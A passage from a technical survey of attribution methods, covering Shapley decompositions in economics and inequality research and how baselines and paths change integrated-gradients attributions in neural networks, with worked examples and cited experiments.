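| Within, out of, into | −6,611 | −13,577 | 17,936 |
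| Into, within, out of | −2,725 | −13,994 | 14,467 |
| Into, out of, within | 2,762 | −13,994 | 8,980 |
| Out of, within, into | −1,809 | −13,577 | 13,134 |
| Out of, into, within | 2,762 | −18,148 | 13,134 |
| Average of the six orders | −2,039 | −13,900 | 13,686 |
| Straight line (IG) | −973 | −14,887 | 13,608 |

The cuts into APEC hurt North America in every order, and those out of APEC help it. But the cuts within APEC cost it $6,611 million if they come first and bring it $2,762 million if they come last.

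The final row uses the formula for IG. Harrison and colleagues reached it independently, 18 years before Sundararajan and colleagues proposed it for neural networks. It was also convenient because the software that solved the model already calculated the slopes the formula needed. Ten regions can cut their barriers one at a time in more than 3.6 million orders, and the straight line gave one split without going through them. In that split, North America's own cuts reduced its welfare by $34,542 million, and Japan's cuts raised North America's welfare by $12,995 million.

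The average and the straight line both treat the packages alike, but the average attributes more than twice as large a loss to the cuts within APEC as the straight line does. The two would agree if welfare were a quadratic function of the tariffs. Harrison and colleagues chose this simulation partly because the model is rather nonlinear in it, so other simulations may show less disagreement. Even here, some results barely change. Japan gains $72,289 million from the cuts within APEC if they come first, and $70,843 million on the straight line. But Australia and New Zealand lose $202 million from those cuts if they come first, and gain $987 million on the straight line.

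Suppose North American negotiators want to know whether to drop the cuts within APEC from the full deal. The model predicts that these cuts add $2,762 million when the other two packages are in place, so dropping them would be a mistake. If the choice is instead between these cuts alone and no deal, the relevant figure is −$6,611 million. The two symmetric methods, the average and the straight line, measure neither effect. Both give the package a negative contribution, which would wrongly suggest dropping it from the full deal.

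### Shapley values in inequality research

Anthony Shorrocks brought Shapley attribution into the study of inequality in a paper that circulated in 1999 and was published in 2013. A researcher chooses a measure of inequality and removes its possible causes one at a time, for example by giving everyone the same level of education. Each cause's contribution is the drop in measured inequality from removing it, averaged over all possible orders of removal.

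*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, recommends the procedure for nonlinear economic models in general. It lists recent uses in research on wealth, disability insurance and education, but still describes the procedure as underused. Researchers can keep the calculation manageable by grouping causes and switching each group as a unit.

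These decompositions can be used to divide a regression's R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the regression explains. Suppose two predictors each have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and 0.8 with each other. Either one alone explains 36% of the variation, but together they explain only 40%, because they carry much of the same information. If the predictors are added one at a time, the first gets 36% and the second gets 4%. Shapley attribution gives each 20%, the average of what a predictor explains alone and what it adds to the other.

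In research on inequality of opportunity, the order can determine whether circumstances that people don't choose seem to be a major or minor cause of inequality. In *Unpacking inequality of opportunity in Chile*, Gradín and Zapata-Román (2024) studied how much of the inequality in labour income is due to such circumstances. They grouped household heads by sex, parents' education, region of birth, Indigenous background and whether they grew up with both parents. They measured inequality with several indices, including the Gini index, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and rises towards 1 as income becomes more concentrated.

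Suppose two people in one group earn 1 and 3, and two in another earn 3 and 9. The Gini index is 0.375. Giving everyone their group's average produces incomes of 2, 2, 6 and 6 and an index of 0.25, so differences between groups seem to account for two-thirds of inequality. If we instead scale incomes so that both groups average 4, each group has incomes of 2 and 6. The index is again 0.25, so removing the differences between groups has lowered inequality by only a third.

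The gap was wider in Chile in 2022, where the first calculation attributed 56% of inequality to birth circumstances and the second attributed 15%. The Shapley average is 36%, which matches the figure published in *Unpacking the Contribution of Birth Circumstances to Inequality Using a Shapley Decomposition* (2026).

Gradín and Zapata-Román object to the common practice of reporting only the first number, 56%. They point out that a government that equalized average incomes across the groups would be disappointed to see inequality fall by only 15%. This is a good argument against using 56% to predict the effect of such a policy, but the Shapley figure of 36% is also more than twice the 15% fall. They prefer the Shapley figure because it gives half the interaction to differences between groups and half to differences within them. They also describe a rule that divides the interaction in proportion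 to the two sources' sizes, which would give about 40%.

One index, the mean log deviation, avoids the conflict. It is exactly the sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them. Both calculations assign half the total to each part in the small example, and both attribute 27% of inequality in Chile to birth circumstances. However, this index gives particular weight to the poorest people, and a researcher may care more about concentration at the top. Choosing it for convenience changes the question, much as explaining the logarithm of a bill does. Among the indices in the study, the Shapley figure ranges from 17%, for an index extremely sensitive to the poorest, to 36% for the Gini.

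Banks use the same approach to explain their forecasts. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which covers US stress tests and loan-loss accounting, warns that replacing inputs in a different order can materially change each input's share. It suggests using the Shapley value to remove that dependence. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) divides the gap between predicted and actual credit losses among models of default, loss severity and early repayment. Its baseline is the actual outcome, and it substitutes one model's estimates at a time.

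Grouping inputs can keep the calculation from using combinations that make no sense. *Two Types of Tertiarization* switches two linked sets of production data together, so it never pairs one set with the other from a different year. In its pooled results, production accounts for about nine-tenths of the rise in services' share. But the choice of groups also affects a Shapley split, as it did in the purchasing example when the firm merged the price with the exchange rate.

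### What an average hides

Averaging by a fixed rule stops an analyst from searching through the orders for a convenient result, and it prevents any cause from gaining because of its position in a formula. Two analysts who use the same rule, data and list of causes will get the same numbers.

But this kind of stability is a property of the rule, and the effects being averaged can still conflict. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) makes this objection about wage gaps, where the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier wage example, four extra years of experience explained $6 of the gap at one group's rate of pay and $8 at the other's, for an average of $7. Suppose instead that each extra year raises pay by $4 in one group and lowers it by 50 cents in the other. The extra experience then explains $16 or −$2, and the average is again $7. Experience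 widens the gap at both groups' rates in the first case, but in the second it widens or narrows the gap depending on which group's rate is used. A researcher may want to tell these cases apart but cannot do so from the Shapley average alone.

Dietzenbacher and Los recommend reporting the average with the range or the standard deviation. This addresses much of the objection, because readers would see that the mix of demand contributed 37% to 53% of the rise in restaurants' labour costs, and the level of demand 26% to 44%. Audoly and colleagues favour the average but praise a study that reported results for one order and then checked several others. Biewen's separate interaction term gives some of the same information, since it shows how much the causes depend on one another.

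Such a range differs from a margin of error because better statistics would not narrow it. All 24 Dutch splits use the same tables and would still differ if those tables were perfect. The range also covers only the splits the researcher calculated, and de Boer's results for retail fell outside it.

The order does not always matter much. *Distributional Decomposition of Consumption Inequality Change During COVID-19* (2026), which compares US households in 2018 and 2022, found that an alternative order did not change the overall pattern. It gives the remaining differences an economic interpretation rather than treating them as errors. In the alternative order, for example, the effect of assets is what happens when assets change while education stays as it was in 2018 and everything else is as it was in 2022. The study suggests choosing the order whose effects have the economic meaning that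 most interests the researcher.

That choice has to depend on the question being asked. Comparing the 24 Dutch splits shows how much the answer depends on the order, but each split adds up exactly to the rise in labour costs, so the data give no grounds for calling one right and the others wrong.

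## How far baselines change attributions in trained models

Integrated gradients (IG) uses a straight-line path from a baseline to the input, but the researcher still has to choose the baseline. Economists who decompose a change between two years can start from the earlier year, whereas a researcher explaining how a network classified a photograph has no earlier photograph to start from.

### One product, several baselines

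The effect of this choice can be calculated exactly for the product x₁x₂. IG multiplies each input's change by the average of the other input's starting and final values, so from a baseline of (b₁, b₂) the attribution to x₁ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{(x_1-b_1)(x_2+b_2)}{2}$$

and exchanging the subscripts gives the attribution to x₂. For the input (2, 3), where the product is 6, the results are as follows.

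| Baseline | Output at the baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 5) | 5 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The attribution to x₂ is 3 with the baseline (1, 1) and −3 with the baseline (1, 5). The output's average slope with respect to x₂ is 1.5 on both lines, but x₂ rises by 2 on the first and falls by 2 on the second. The negative sign therefore means that x₂ is below its baseline value, not that a higher x₂ would lower the output.

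An attribution can also change sign because the slope changes sign. From the baseline (−3, 1), x₂ rises by 2 but gets an attribution of −1, because x₁ is negative for most of the path, where raising x₂ lowers the product. This can easily happen when engineers have subtracted the average from each input.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) observe in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that many researchers keep only the absolute values of attributions. Doing so here would hide the reversal, because x₂ would get 3 from each of the baselines (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 5).

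### Averaging over many baselines

Expected Gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, avoids relying on a single baseline by averaging IG over examples from the training data. Sarpong and Commey give the formula as

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{b,\,t}\left[(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+t(x-b)\bigr)\right]$$

where b is a random training example and t a random number between 0 and 1. In practice, a program draws many such pairs and averages the results.

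This differs from using the average training example as a single baseline. For the product, averaging the IG formula over random baselines gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}_1] = \frac{(x_1-m_1)(x_2+m_2)}{2}-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b_1,b_2)}{2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the average baseline values. The first term is the attribution from the average baseline. The attribution to x₂ is lower by the same half of the covariance.

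Suppose half the baselines are (0, 0) and half are (2, 2). IG gives attributions of 3 and 3 from (0, 0) and 0 and 2 from (2, 2), so the average attributions are 1.5 and 2.5. From the average baseline, (1, 1), IG gives 2 and 3. The average attributions are each 0.5 lower because the two baseline coordinates have a covariance of 1. If the baselines are (0, 2) and (2, 0) instead, their average is still (1, 1), but the covariance is −1 and the average attributions are 2.5 and 3.5.

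The covariance appears because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If customers who buy more also pay lower prices, the average bill is smaller than the average quantity times the average price. A customer's bill then exceeds the average bill by more than it exceeds the bill of an imaginary average customer, and IG splits the extra amount equally between price and quantity. Two analysts with the same model, customer and averages can get different attributions if price and quantity are correlated differently in their customer records. This cannot happen in a linear model, which has no products to average.

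Some researchers give certain baselines more influence than others. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) weights each baseline using a fitness score, with six baselines by default. In the example with (0, 0) and (2, 2), giving (0, 0) three-quarters of the weight changes the attributions from 1.5 and 2.5 to 2.25 and 2.75. The weights may make the explanation more useful, but they also change what the input is compared with.

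### Common choices

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared several baselines for image classifiers and connected the choice to the more general problem of how to represent a missing input to a model that always expects one. According to Morasso and colleagues, Sturmfels et al. tried black images, noise, blurred images and the image furthest from the input, and found that none was best.

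Each common choice suits a different question.

| Baseline | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or a black image | What does this input add to an absence of signal? | Zero may be an ordinary value, such as a black pixel or a temperature of 0°C |
| Blurred copy of the input | What does the fine detail add? | Areas that are already smooth hardly change, so they get little attribution |
| Average input | How does this input differ from the average? | The average may resemble no real input |
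| Training examples (Expected Gradients) | How does this input differ from real ones, on average? | The answer depends on correlations in the data |
| Input with a neutral output | What moved the model away from indecision? | Many different inputs have a neutral output |

Even "absence of signal" can mean different things. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of models that detect depression from electrical activity in the brain, used IG with two baselines, a flat recording of zeros and random noise that matched the training data's mean and variance but had no meaningful pattern over time. The noise is more useful for testing whether the model relies on rhythms, because the flat recording also removes the ordinary level of activity.

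For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline embedding of all zeros, which no actual word has. They chose it because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents no importance at all. For images, they note that random noise represents the absence of an object as well as a black image does, but that the black baseline may show edges more cleanly. Cleaner edges make an attribution easier to read, but not more faithful to what the model does.

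### Inputs that match the baseline

IG multiplies each input's average slope by the input's difference from its baseline value, so an input that equals its baseline value always gets zero. In the running example, the baseline (1, 3) gives x₁ an attribution of 3 and x₂ an attribution of 0, even though setting x₂ to zero would make the product zero. Shapley attribution has the same limitation, because switching an input to the value it already has changes nothing.

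With a black baseline, the black pixels in a photograph get zero attribution even if the model recognised the object by its dark colour. Pixels that are nearly black usually get small attributions too. Sarpong and Commey warn that a zero baseline mixes up an input's importance to the model with its difference from zero.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* shows the effect of the baseline on attributions for a model of the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified, chaotic atmosphere. With the average state as the baseline, all three variables seem to have little importance near the centre of the system's range. States there are close to the average, so small attributions do not show that the model is insensitive to the variables.

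One remedy is to use the baseline furthest from the input within the permitted range, so that no feature gets zero attribution just because its value matches the baseline. If x₁ and x₂ can each lie between 0 and 5, this baseline for (2, 3) is (5, 0), and the attributions are −4.5 and 10.5. But the baseline now depends on the input, so two inputs may get different attributions partly because they were compared with different baselines.

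Averaging over training examples also helps, because few of them match the input exactly. For a product, though, a feature can still get zero attribution when its value equals the average of the baselines. In the running example, x₂ gets 1.5 from the baseline (1, 2) and −1.5 from (1, 4), which average to zero.

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is plausible for an object photographed against black. A black baseline gives the background pixels no attribution because they match it. Expected Gradients instead uses training photographs as baselines, and most of these aren't black in the same places, so the background pixels can receive attribution.

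### Experiments that change only the baseline

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured how much the baseline matters for ResNet18, an image classifier, on 500 photographs from ImageNet. They scored attributions with two tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those with the largest attributions, and the model's confidence should fall quickly if the ranking is good. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to an uninformative image, and confidence should rise quickly. The combined score is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

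| Baseline | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Guided IG and Spectral IG, which Kim and colleagues propose, follow different paths from IG. Replacing the black image with a blurred copy nearly doubles IG's score, reduces Spectral IG's lead over IG from 0.189 to 0.010, and puts IG ahead of Guided IG. Someone who compared the methods using only black baselines would have attributed the larger lead to the path. The experiment covers one network and one type of score, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

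Text classifiers can be less sensitive to the baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared four baselines: zeros, an average embedding, and the embeddings of the mask token that stands for a hidden word and of the padding that fills out short texts. It scored the attributions by removing the highest-ranked words, or keeping only those, and observing the model's output. The scores depended only weakly on the baseline. In one comparison, the mask did best, zeros did slightly worse, and padding and the average did worst. The study settled on zeros as the most reliable. Because the scores depend mainly on which words rank highest, the attributions themselves may have differed even where the scores were similar.

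Morasso and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with two classes, including a set of 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information about the class. The networks classified at least 97% of the test examples correctly. For the same network and image, the attributions were all positive when the baseline was close to the image and on the boundary between the classes, but a mix of positive and negative when the baseline was chosen at random.

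### Deletion tests have a baseline of their own

A deletion test can't settle which baseline is best, because the value that replaces a deleted input is itself a baseline. The researcher has to put something in its place because a network needs a value for every input.

In the running example, the output before deletion is 6. The input whose deletion lowers the output more should rank first.

| Replacement values | Output without x₁ | Output without x₂ | Ranked first by the test | IG from the same baseline |
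|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Tie | 3 and 3 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | x₂ | 2 and 3 |
| (1, 5) | 3 | 10 | x₁ | 4 and −3 |

The test agrees with IG in every row. This is no coincidence, because subtracting the two IG formulas gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1-\mathrm{IG}_2 = x_1b_2-b_1x_2$$

The first term on the right is the output after deleting x₂ and the second is the output after deleting x₁. The difference between the two attributions therefore equals the difference between the drops in output that the two deletions cause. For a product of two inputs, a deletion test always confirms IG's ranking when IG uses the test's replacement values as its baseline.

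A network that takes thousands of pixels as input will not follow this rule exactly, but the test can still favour attributions whose baseline resembles the test's replacement values. For example, insertion tests often start from a blurred image, which could give IG with a blurred baseline an advantage. Sarpong and Commey point out that insertion scores depend on the starting image and deletion scores on the replacement value.

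Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, also object that deletion tests can give all the credit to each of two inputs. They compare this to asking who is responsible for a couple's child. There would be no child without the father or without the mother, so the test would give each of them all the credit. The same happens with the product when the replacement is zero, because deleting either input removes the whole 6.

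The network may also never have been trained on anything like an image with holes in it. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy from Hooker and colleagues, who remove the highest-ranked inputs from all the data, train a new network and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removals. The new network is trained on data with gaps, but someone still has to decide what to fill them with. The comparison also measures what a new network can learn from the remaining inputs, not how the original network used them.

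Researchers can avoid replacements by checking whether the attributions fall on the object people see in the photograph. However, a model may rely on the background, in which case an accurate attribution would score badly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf may be part of the evidence.

Cui and Fan prefer to measure how far the sum of the attributions is from the output difference. This shows how accurate the calculation is. It does not favour any baseline, but it cannot help anyone choose one, because all five rows of the first table add up exactly. Cui and Fan applied IG to DETR, a model that finds objects in photographs, using 1,194 images, a black baseline and up to 2,000 steps. The error for class probabilities was 0.27 when they attributed the output to features from an early part of the model and 0.03 for features from a later part.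 They expect the error to be smaller when fewer nonlinear operations separate the features from the output.

A deletion test is most useful when the replacement value could really occur. If a broken sensor reports zero, replacing its reading with zero shows how the model would respond to the fault. This doesn't show that zero is the right baseline for explaining an ordinary reading.

### Is there a correct baseline?

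Sundararajan and colleagues think most networks have a natural baseline. They recommend looking for one with an output near zero, so that the attributions divide up the model's output for the input, not just the difference between that output and the baseline's. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. For example, an adversary could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If a researcher used that picture as the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the attributions could include artefacts of the altered microscope.

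The output condition leaves the attributions largely undetermined. In the first table, the baselines (0, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 0) all have an output of zero, but they give attributions of 3 and 3, 8 and −2, and 0 and 6. The choice of baseline therefore depends mostly on the second condition, which in turn depends on what counts as a signal.

Morasso and colleagues propose a more specific rule for classifiers. The baseline should resemble the training data, be as close as possible to the input, and lie on the decision boundary, where the model assigns both classes equal probability. To find candidates, their algorithm starts from an example and repeatedly moves it towards a random training example of whichever class currently has the lower predicted probability. The steps shrink as the two probabilities approach each other, and the search stops when they are equal. Checks with two existing methods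 for mapping decision boundaries largely confirmed that the algorithm had found the boundary.

They choose the closest point because a line from a distant one may cross the boundary several times, which they think corrupts the attributions. They also choose it because it makes all the attributions positive. The shortest route from a smooth boundary leaves it at a right angle, in the direction in which the output rises fastest. Each input therefore moves in the direction that raises the output, at least near the boundary.

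The positive signs in their experiments are therefore weak evidence for the rule, because they follow from how the rule chooses the baseline. They can also hide the direction of an input's effect. Suppose a linear model's score is 2x₁ − x₂, the boundary is at zero, and the input is (3, 1), with a score of 5. The closest point on the boundary is (1, 2), which gives attributions of 4 and 1. The attribution to x₂ is positive although raising x₂ lowers the score. Morasso and colleagues recommend examining the slope and the distance separately, which would reveal the negative slope for x₂.

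For this model, the rule also gives every input attributions in the ratio 4 to 1, so the split doesn't show what distinguishes one case from another. The attributions also depend on the units. If x₂ is recorded in units half as large, they become 4.71 and 0.29, because a different point on the boundary is now the closest. Affine scale invariance does not prevent this, because the rule picks a new baseline instead of converting the old one to the new units.

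Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only IG, and only on artificial data. Their rule also needs a decision boundary, and a model that predicts a temperature or a price does not have one.

Cui and Fan argue that the output should not determine the baseline. In their view, requiring a near-zero output at the baseline seems to work because many classifiers convert their scores into probabilities, most of which are close to zero. When DETR receives a black image, it still returns boxes and class scores. The attributions for the left edge of a box around a cat therefore explain the difference between that edge's position and the position the model predicts for it in a black image.

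They hold that any input can serve as the baseline, as long as the researcher claims to explain only the difference from it. They apply the same principle inside the network by running the baseline image through it and using the resulting activations as the baseline for each layer. The attributions at every layer then explain the same difference in output, which avoids a problem with averages noted earlier.

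Sarpong and Commey similarly consider dependence on the baseline a failure only if a researcher does not state the baseline or presents the attributions as the only correct ones. Otherwise, they think it is what the method should do. In their checklist for publications, they ask researchers to report the baseline or, if there are many, the distribution they came from and the number of samples.

The calculations for the product support this side of the dispute, since no general rule based on the output selects a single split, and the rule based on distance depends on units. But a stated baseline is not necessarily a sensible one. For example, a lender could report that it compared an applicant with a person of age zero and no income, and the comparison would be of no use to the applicant.

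The purpose of an explanation sometimes narrows the choice of baseline considerably. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics that averaged IG over baselines taken from background events, the ordinary collisions from which physicists try to separate rare signals. This gave more meaningful attributions than an all-zero baseline did. Physicists want to know how a signal differs from the background, so they have a reason to use those events regardless of how the attributions turn out. Someone who asks only why a network labelled a photograph "dog" has not specified what the photograph should be compared with.

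## Tests of other paths and of known answers in neural networks

Integrated gradients (IG) uses inputs on the straight line between the baseline and the actual input, so choosing a baseline determines all of them. Many of these inputs resemble nothing in the network's training data. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that IG changes all the words of a sentence at once, so the intermediate sentences may mean nothing, or something quite different from the original. In weather models, even a line between two realistic states can pass through states with no physical meaning, according to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*.

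Noise is another reason to use a path other than the straight line. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found that the slopes for individual pixels can be about ten times as large as the slope along the line. The large slopes mostly cancel in the total, so completeness still holds, but they still affect the attributions of individual pixels. Their directions tend to be correlated from one step to the next, so these effects add up instead of averaging out, and irrelevant pixels accumulate attribution.

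Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show a related effect with only two inputs. They placed a bump in a function's output, moved it around a circle, and recorded the attributions at (1, 1). The bump never came near that point, but IG's split between the two inputs changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to (1, 1). When the line passes along one side of the bump, the output rises and falls back, so the total attribution doesn't change. But the slope perpendicular to the line keeps the same sign throughout, so one input gains what the other loses.

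### Letting the model choose the path

Guided IG, which Kapishnikov and colleagues propose, also starts at the baseline. At each step it moves only the pixels with the smallest slopes, typically the lowest 10% of those that have not yet reached their final values. The aim is a path with as little noise as possible. Finding the best path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so the method chooses the best next step instead.

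The running example, x₁x₂ from (1, 1) to (2, 3), shows how much the choice of units can matter for Guided IG on a product. Both slopes start at 1, so they are tied. Recording x₂ in units half as large halves its slope, so x₂ moves all the way to 3 before x₁ starts, and the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 2. Recording x₁ in units half as large instead gives 1 and 4. Guided IG therefore lacks affine scale invariance, and on this product either change of units leads to one of the two extremes that the straight line avoids.

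It also breaks linearity. On a fixed path, linearity is automatic, because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. When the path depends on the model, adding a term can change the route:

| Model | Moves first | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ + x₁ | x₂ | 4 | 2 |
| 2x₂ | Makes no difference | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of the two attributions | | 4 | 6 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁ + 2x₂ | x₁ | 2 | 8 |

Adding the term 2x₂ halves x₁'s attribution, even though the term does not contain x₁. For the same reason, an analyst can't explain an average of several networks by averaging their Guided IG attributions. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave additivity for further study. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem still covers Guided IG, because their narrower version of linearity concerns only sums of single-input functions, which every path splits in the same way.

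Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG preserves symmetry, because tied inputs move together. However, a small difference between the inputs can break this equality. For x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each input gets an attribution of 0.5. If the end point is (1, 1.01), x₂ becomes slightly larger than x₁ in the first small step. The slope with respect to x₂ is then the smaller one, so x₂ reaches its end value first, and nearly all the attribution goes to x₁.

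The results on trained networks are mixed. One test measured how well attributions matched outlines drawn by people, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1. On ImageNet photographs, Guided IG raised the score of one network's attributions from 0.655 to 0.712. On 165 retinal scans, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to return to IG's straight line at 20 points raised the retinal score to 0.863, so some of the benefit there comes from staying close to IG. Guided IG's lead on the photographs also depended on the baseline, shrinking from 0.057 with a black image to 0.033 with an average over two random baselines.

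### Blurred images and real words

A blur path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually restores the detail, so every intermediate input is a recognisable, if fuzzy, picture. The path depends on the photograph but not on the network, which preserves linearity. It can break symmetry, however, because two pixels with the same starting and final values take different routes if their neighbours differ. A pixel's value can also reverse direction. For example, a dark dot inside a bright patch on a dark background first brightens as the patch sharpens, then darkens as the dot appears. The limits that hold for monotone paths therefore do not apply.

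In the tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, a blur path scored 0.662 on the same ImageNet network, barely above IG. On a second collection of photographs it scored 0.619, compared with 0.557 for IG, and on the retinal scans it did slightly worse than IG.

Other researchers keep the path close to real data. For text, Sanyal and Ren proposed a version of IG in 2021 in which every intermediate point is an actual word. Enguehard compared this version with plain IG on three language models and three collections of reviews, using three measures and the mask token as the baseline. Plain IG did better in 26 of the 27 comparisons. Part of the reason may be that real words can still form an unrealistic sentence.

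Attributions along a path through the data still satisfy completeness, and they satisfy linearity if the path is the same for every model. But they depend on the data as well as on the model, which may be what an analyst wants. If the data for the running example lay along the curve x₁ = 1 + t, x₂ = 1 + 2t², a path along that curve would attribute 1.67 to x₁ and 3.33 to x₂. Other data would give a different split for the same model.

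### One word at a time

Enguehard's method, Sequential IG, gives each word a separate baseline, which is the same sentence with only that word masked. Each path therefore changes only that word's embedding. Within each word, the attributions sum to the difference between the output for the full sentence and the output with the word masked. Across the sentence, they need not sum to the total change in output. In one test with 50 steps, their sum differed from the total change by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for IG.

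In the running example, Sequential IG gives 3 and 4, the effects of moving each input back alone. It thus gives up completeness to match real interventions. The integral is also unnecessary for whole words, because masking each word and running the model again gives the same scores, up to the common factor by which Enguehard rescales them. Masking takes 26 runs for a 25-word sentence, whereas Enguehard reports up to five days of computing for 2,000 film reviews.

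Sequential IG beat IG in 23 of the 27 comparisons. On one set of reviews, masking the fifth of the words that Sequential IG ranked highest lowered BERT's log-odds for its prediction by 1.19, compared with 0.98 for IG's ranking. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because Sequential IG ranks words by the effect of masking them and the test also works by masking words.

### Averaging along the line and over noise

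Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, stay on the straight line but average IG over many baselines spread along it. They prove that this is the same as going along the line once and giving each step a weight. With evenly spread baselines, the weight rises steadily from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input:

$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 t\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt$$

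In the running example, the attributions are 1.17 and 1.67. They add up to 2.83, which is the final output of 6 minus the average output along the line. The method does not satisfy ordinary completeness, but it satisfies linearity and symmetry. It also satisfies affine scale invariance because it weights all inputs alike on a straight line.

Kamalov and colleagues prove that random noise in the slopes causes only a third as much variance in their method as in IG, and they confirm this on three small functions with artificial noise. They do not test a trained network. The variance falls partly because the attributions shrink. For a linear model, the method's weights halve every attribution but reduce the standard deviation of the noise only to 58% of its value in IG, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attributions.

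Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, moves through probability distributions instead of single inputs. For an image, it begins with random pixels and ends with the photograph plus a little noise. At each stage it averages the network's output over many samples, and it attributes the change in this average to the pixels. Completeness holds for the average output, not for the output on the photograph itself. A bump in the network's output far from the photograph has less influence on the attributions because the early averages cover a wide area.

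However, averaging does not determine how to split a product between its inputs. If the noise in x₁ is independent of the noise in x₂, the average of x₁x₂ is the product of the two means. When the means move in a straight line from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the attributions are again 2 and 3.

Murphy and Shrestha compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the scores for ResNet-50, an image classifier:

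| Method | Insertion minus deletion, ranked by size | Insertion minus deletion, positive evidence only | Share of positive attribution on the object | Prediction of removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.518 | 0.020 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.579 | 0.036 |
| Blur path | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.566 | 0.003 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.596 | 0.080 |

All three alternatives beat IG on the first three measures. The insertion and deletion tests fill in missing pixels from a blurred copy of the photograph, which could favour the blur path. The last column shows the correlation between the attributions of a random set of pixels and the effect of removing them, and even the best value is close to zero. Reveal-IG took about seven times as long as IG. The differences were smaller on tabular data, and IG did slightly better in one test on house prices.

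Here is what each method keeps, assuming exact calculation. Some entries follow from the methods' definitions and not from published proofs.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry | Affine scale invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guided IG | Yes | No | Yes, for exact ties | No |
| Blur path | Yes, from the blurred copy | Yes | No | Only if all pixels change scale together |
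| Fixed path through data | Yes | Yes | Not in general | Only if the rule for finding the path ignores units |
| Sequential IG | Within each word | Before rescaling | Within each word | Yes |
| Path-Sampled IG | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reveal-IG | For the average output | If the noise levels do not depend on the model | If both inputs have the same noise | If the noise is converted too |

### Molecule detectors built by hand

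When an attribution looks strange, the method may be at fault, or the network may have learned something strange. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, remove this doubt by setting every weight in 14 networks by hand instead of training them. Each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms in a molecule. The networks pass messages between neighbouring atoms, and each message is the product of a term for the sender, a term for the receiver and a term for the bond. Tests on millions of real molecules found no errors.

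Each atom's true label is 1 if it belongs to the motif and 0 otherwise, and a perfect attribution ranks every motif atom above every other atom. The baseline sets all features to zero, which represents absence here because an atom with zero features neither sends nor receives messages. In most models, this choice would be debatable.

With a final stage that outputs exactly 0 or 1, IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested for 11 of the 14 motifs. Its average score was 0.999, where guessing scores 0.5. The slope at the input scored 0.5, because the output is flat there. With a final stage that takes the maximum over atoms instead, IG's average fell to 0.971. If a molecule contains the motif twice, the maximum passes the slopes to only one copy.

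The failures are more instructive. For one motif, IG made mistakes in about 15% of molecules, and Matuszek and colleagues traced a typical one to the path. The molecule has a nitrogen atom with four carbon neighbours, one of which lies outside the motif. A unit in the network detects nitrogen atoms of this kind. At a fraction t of the way along the straight line, each of the three terms in a message has shrunk to t times its full value, so the message has shrunk to t³. The unit's output is

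$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4t^3-3)$$

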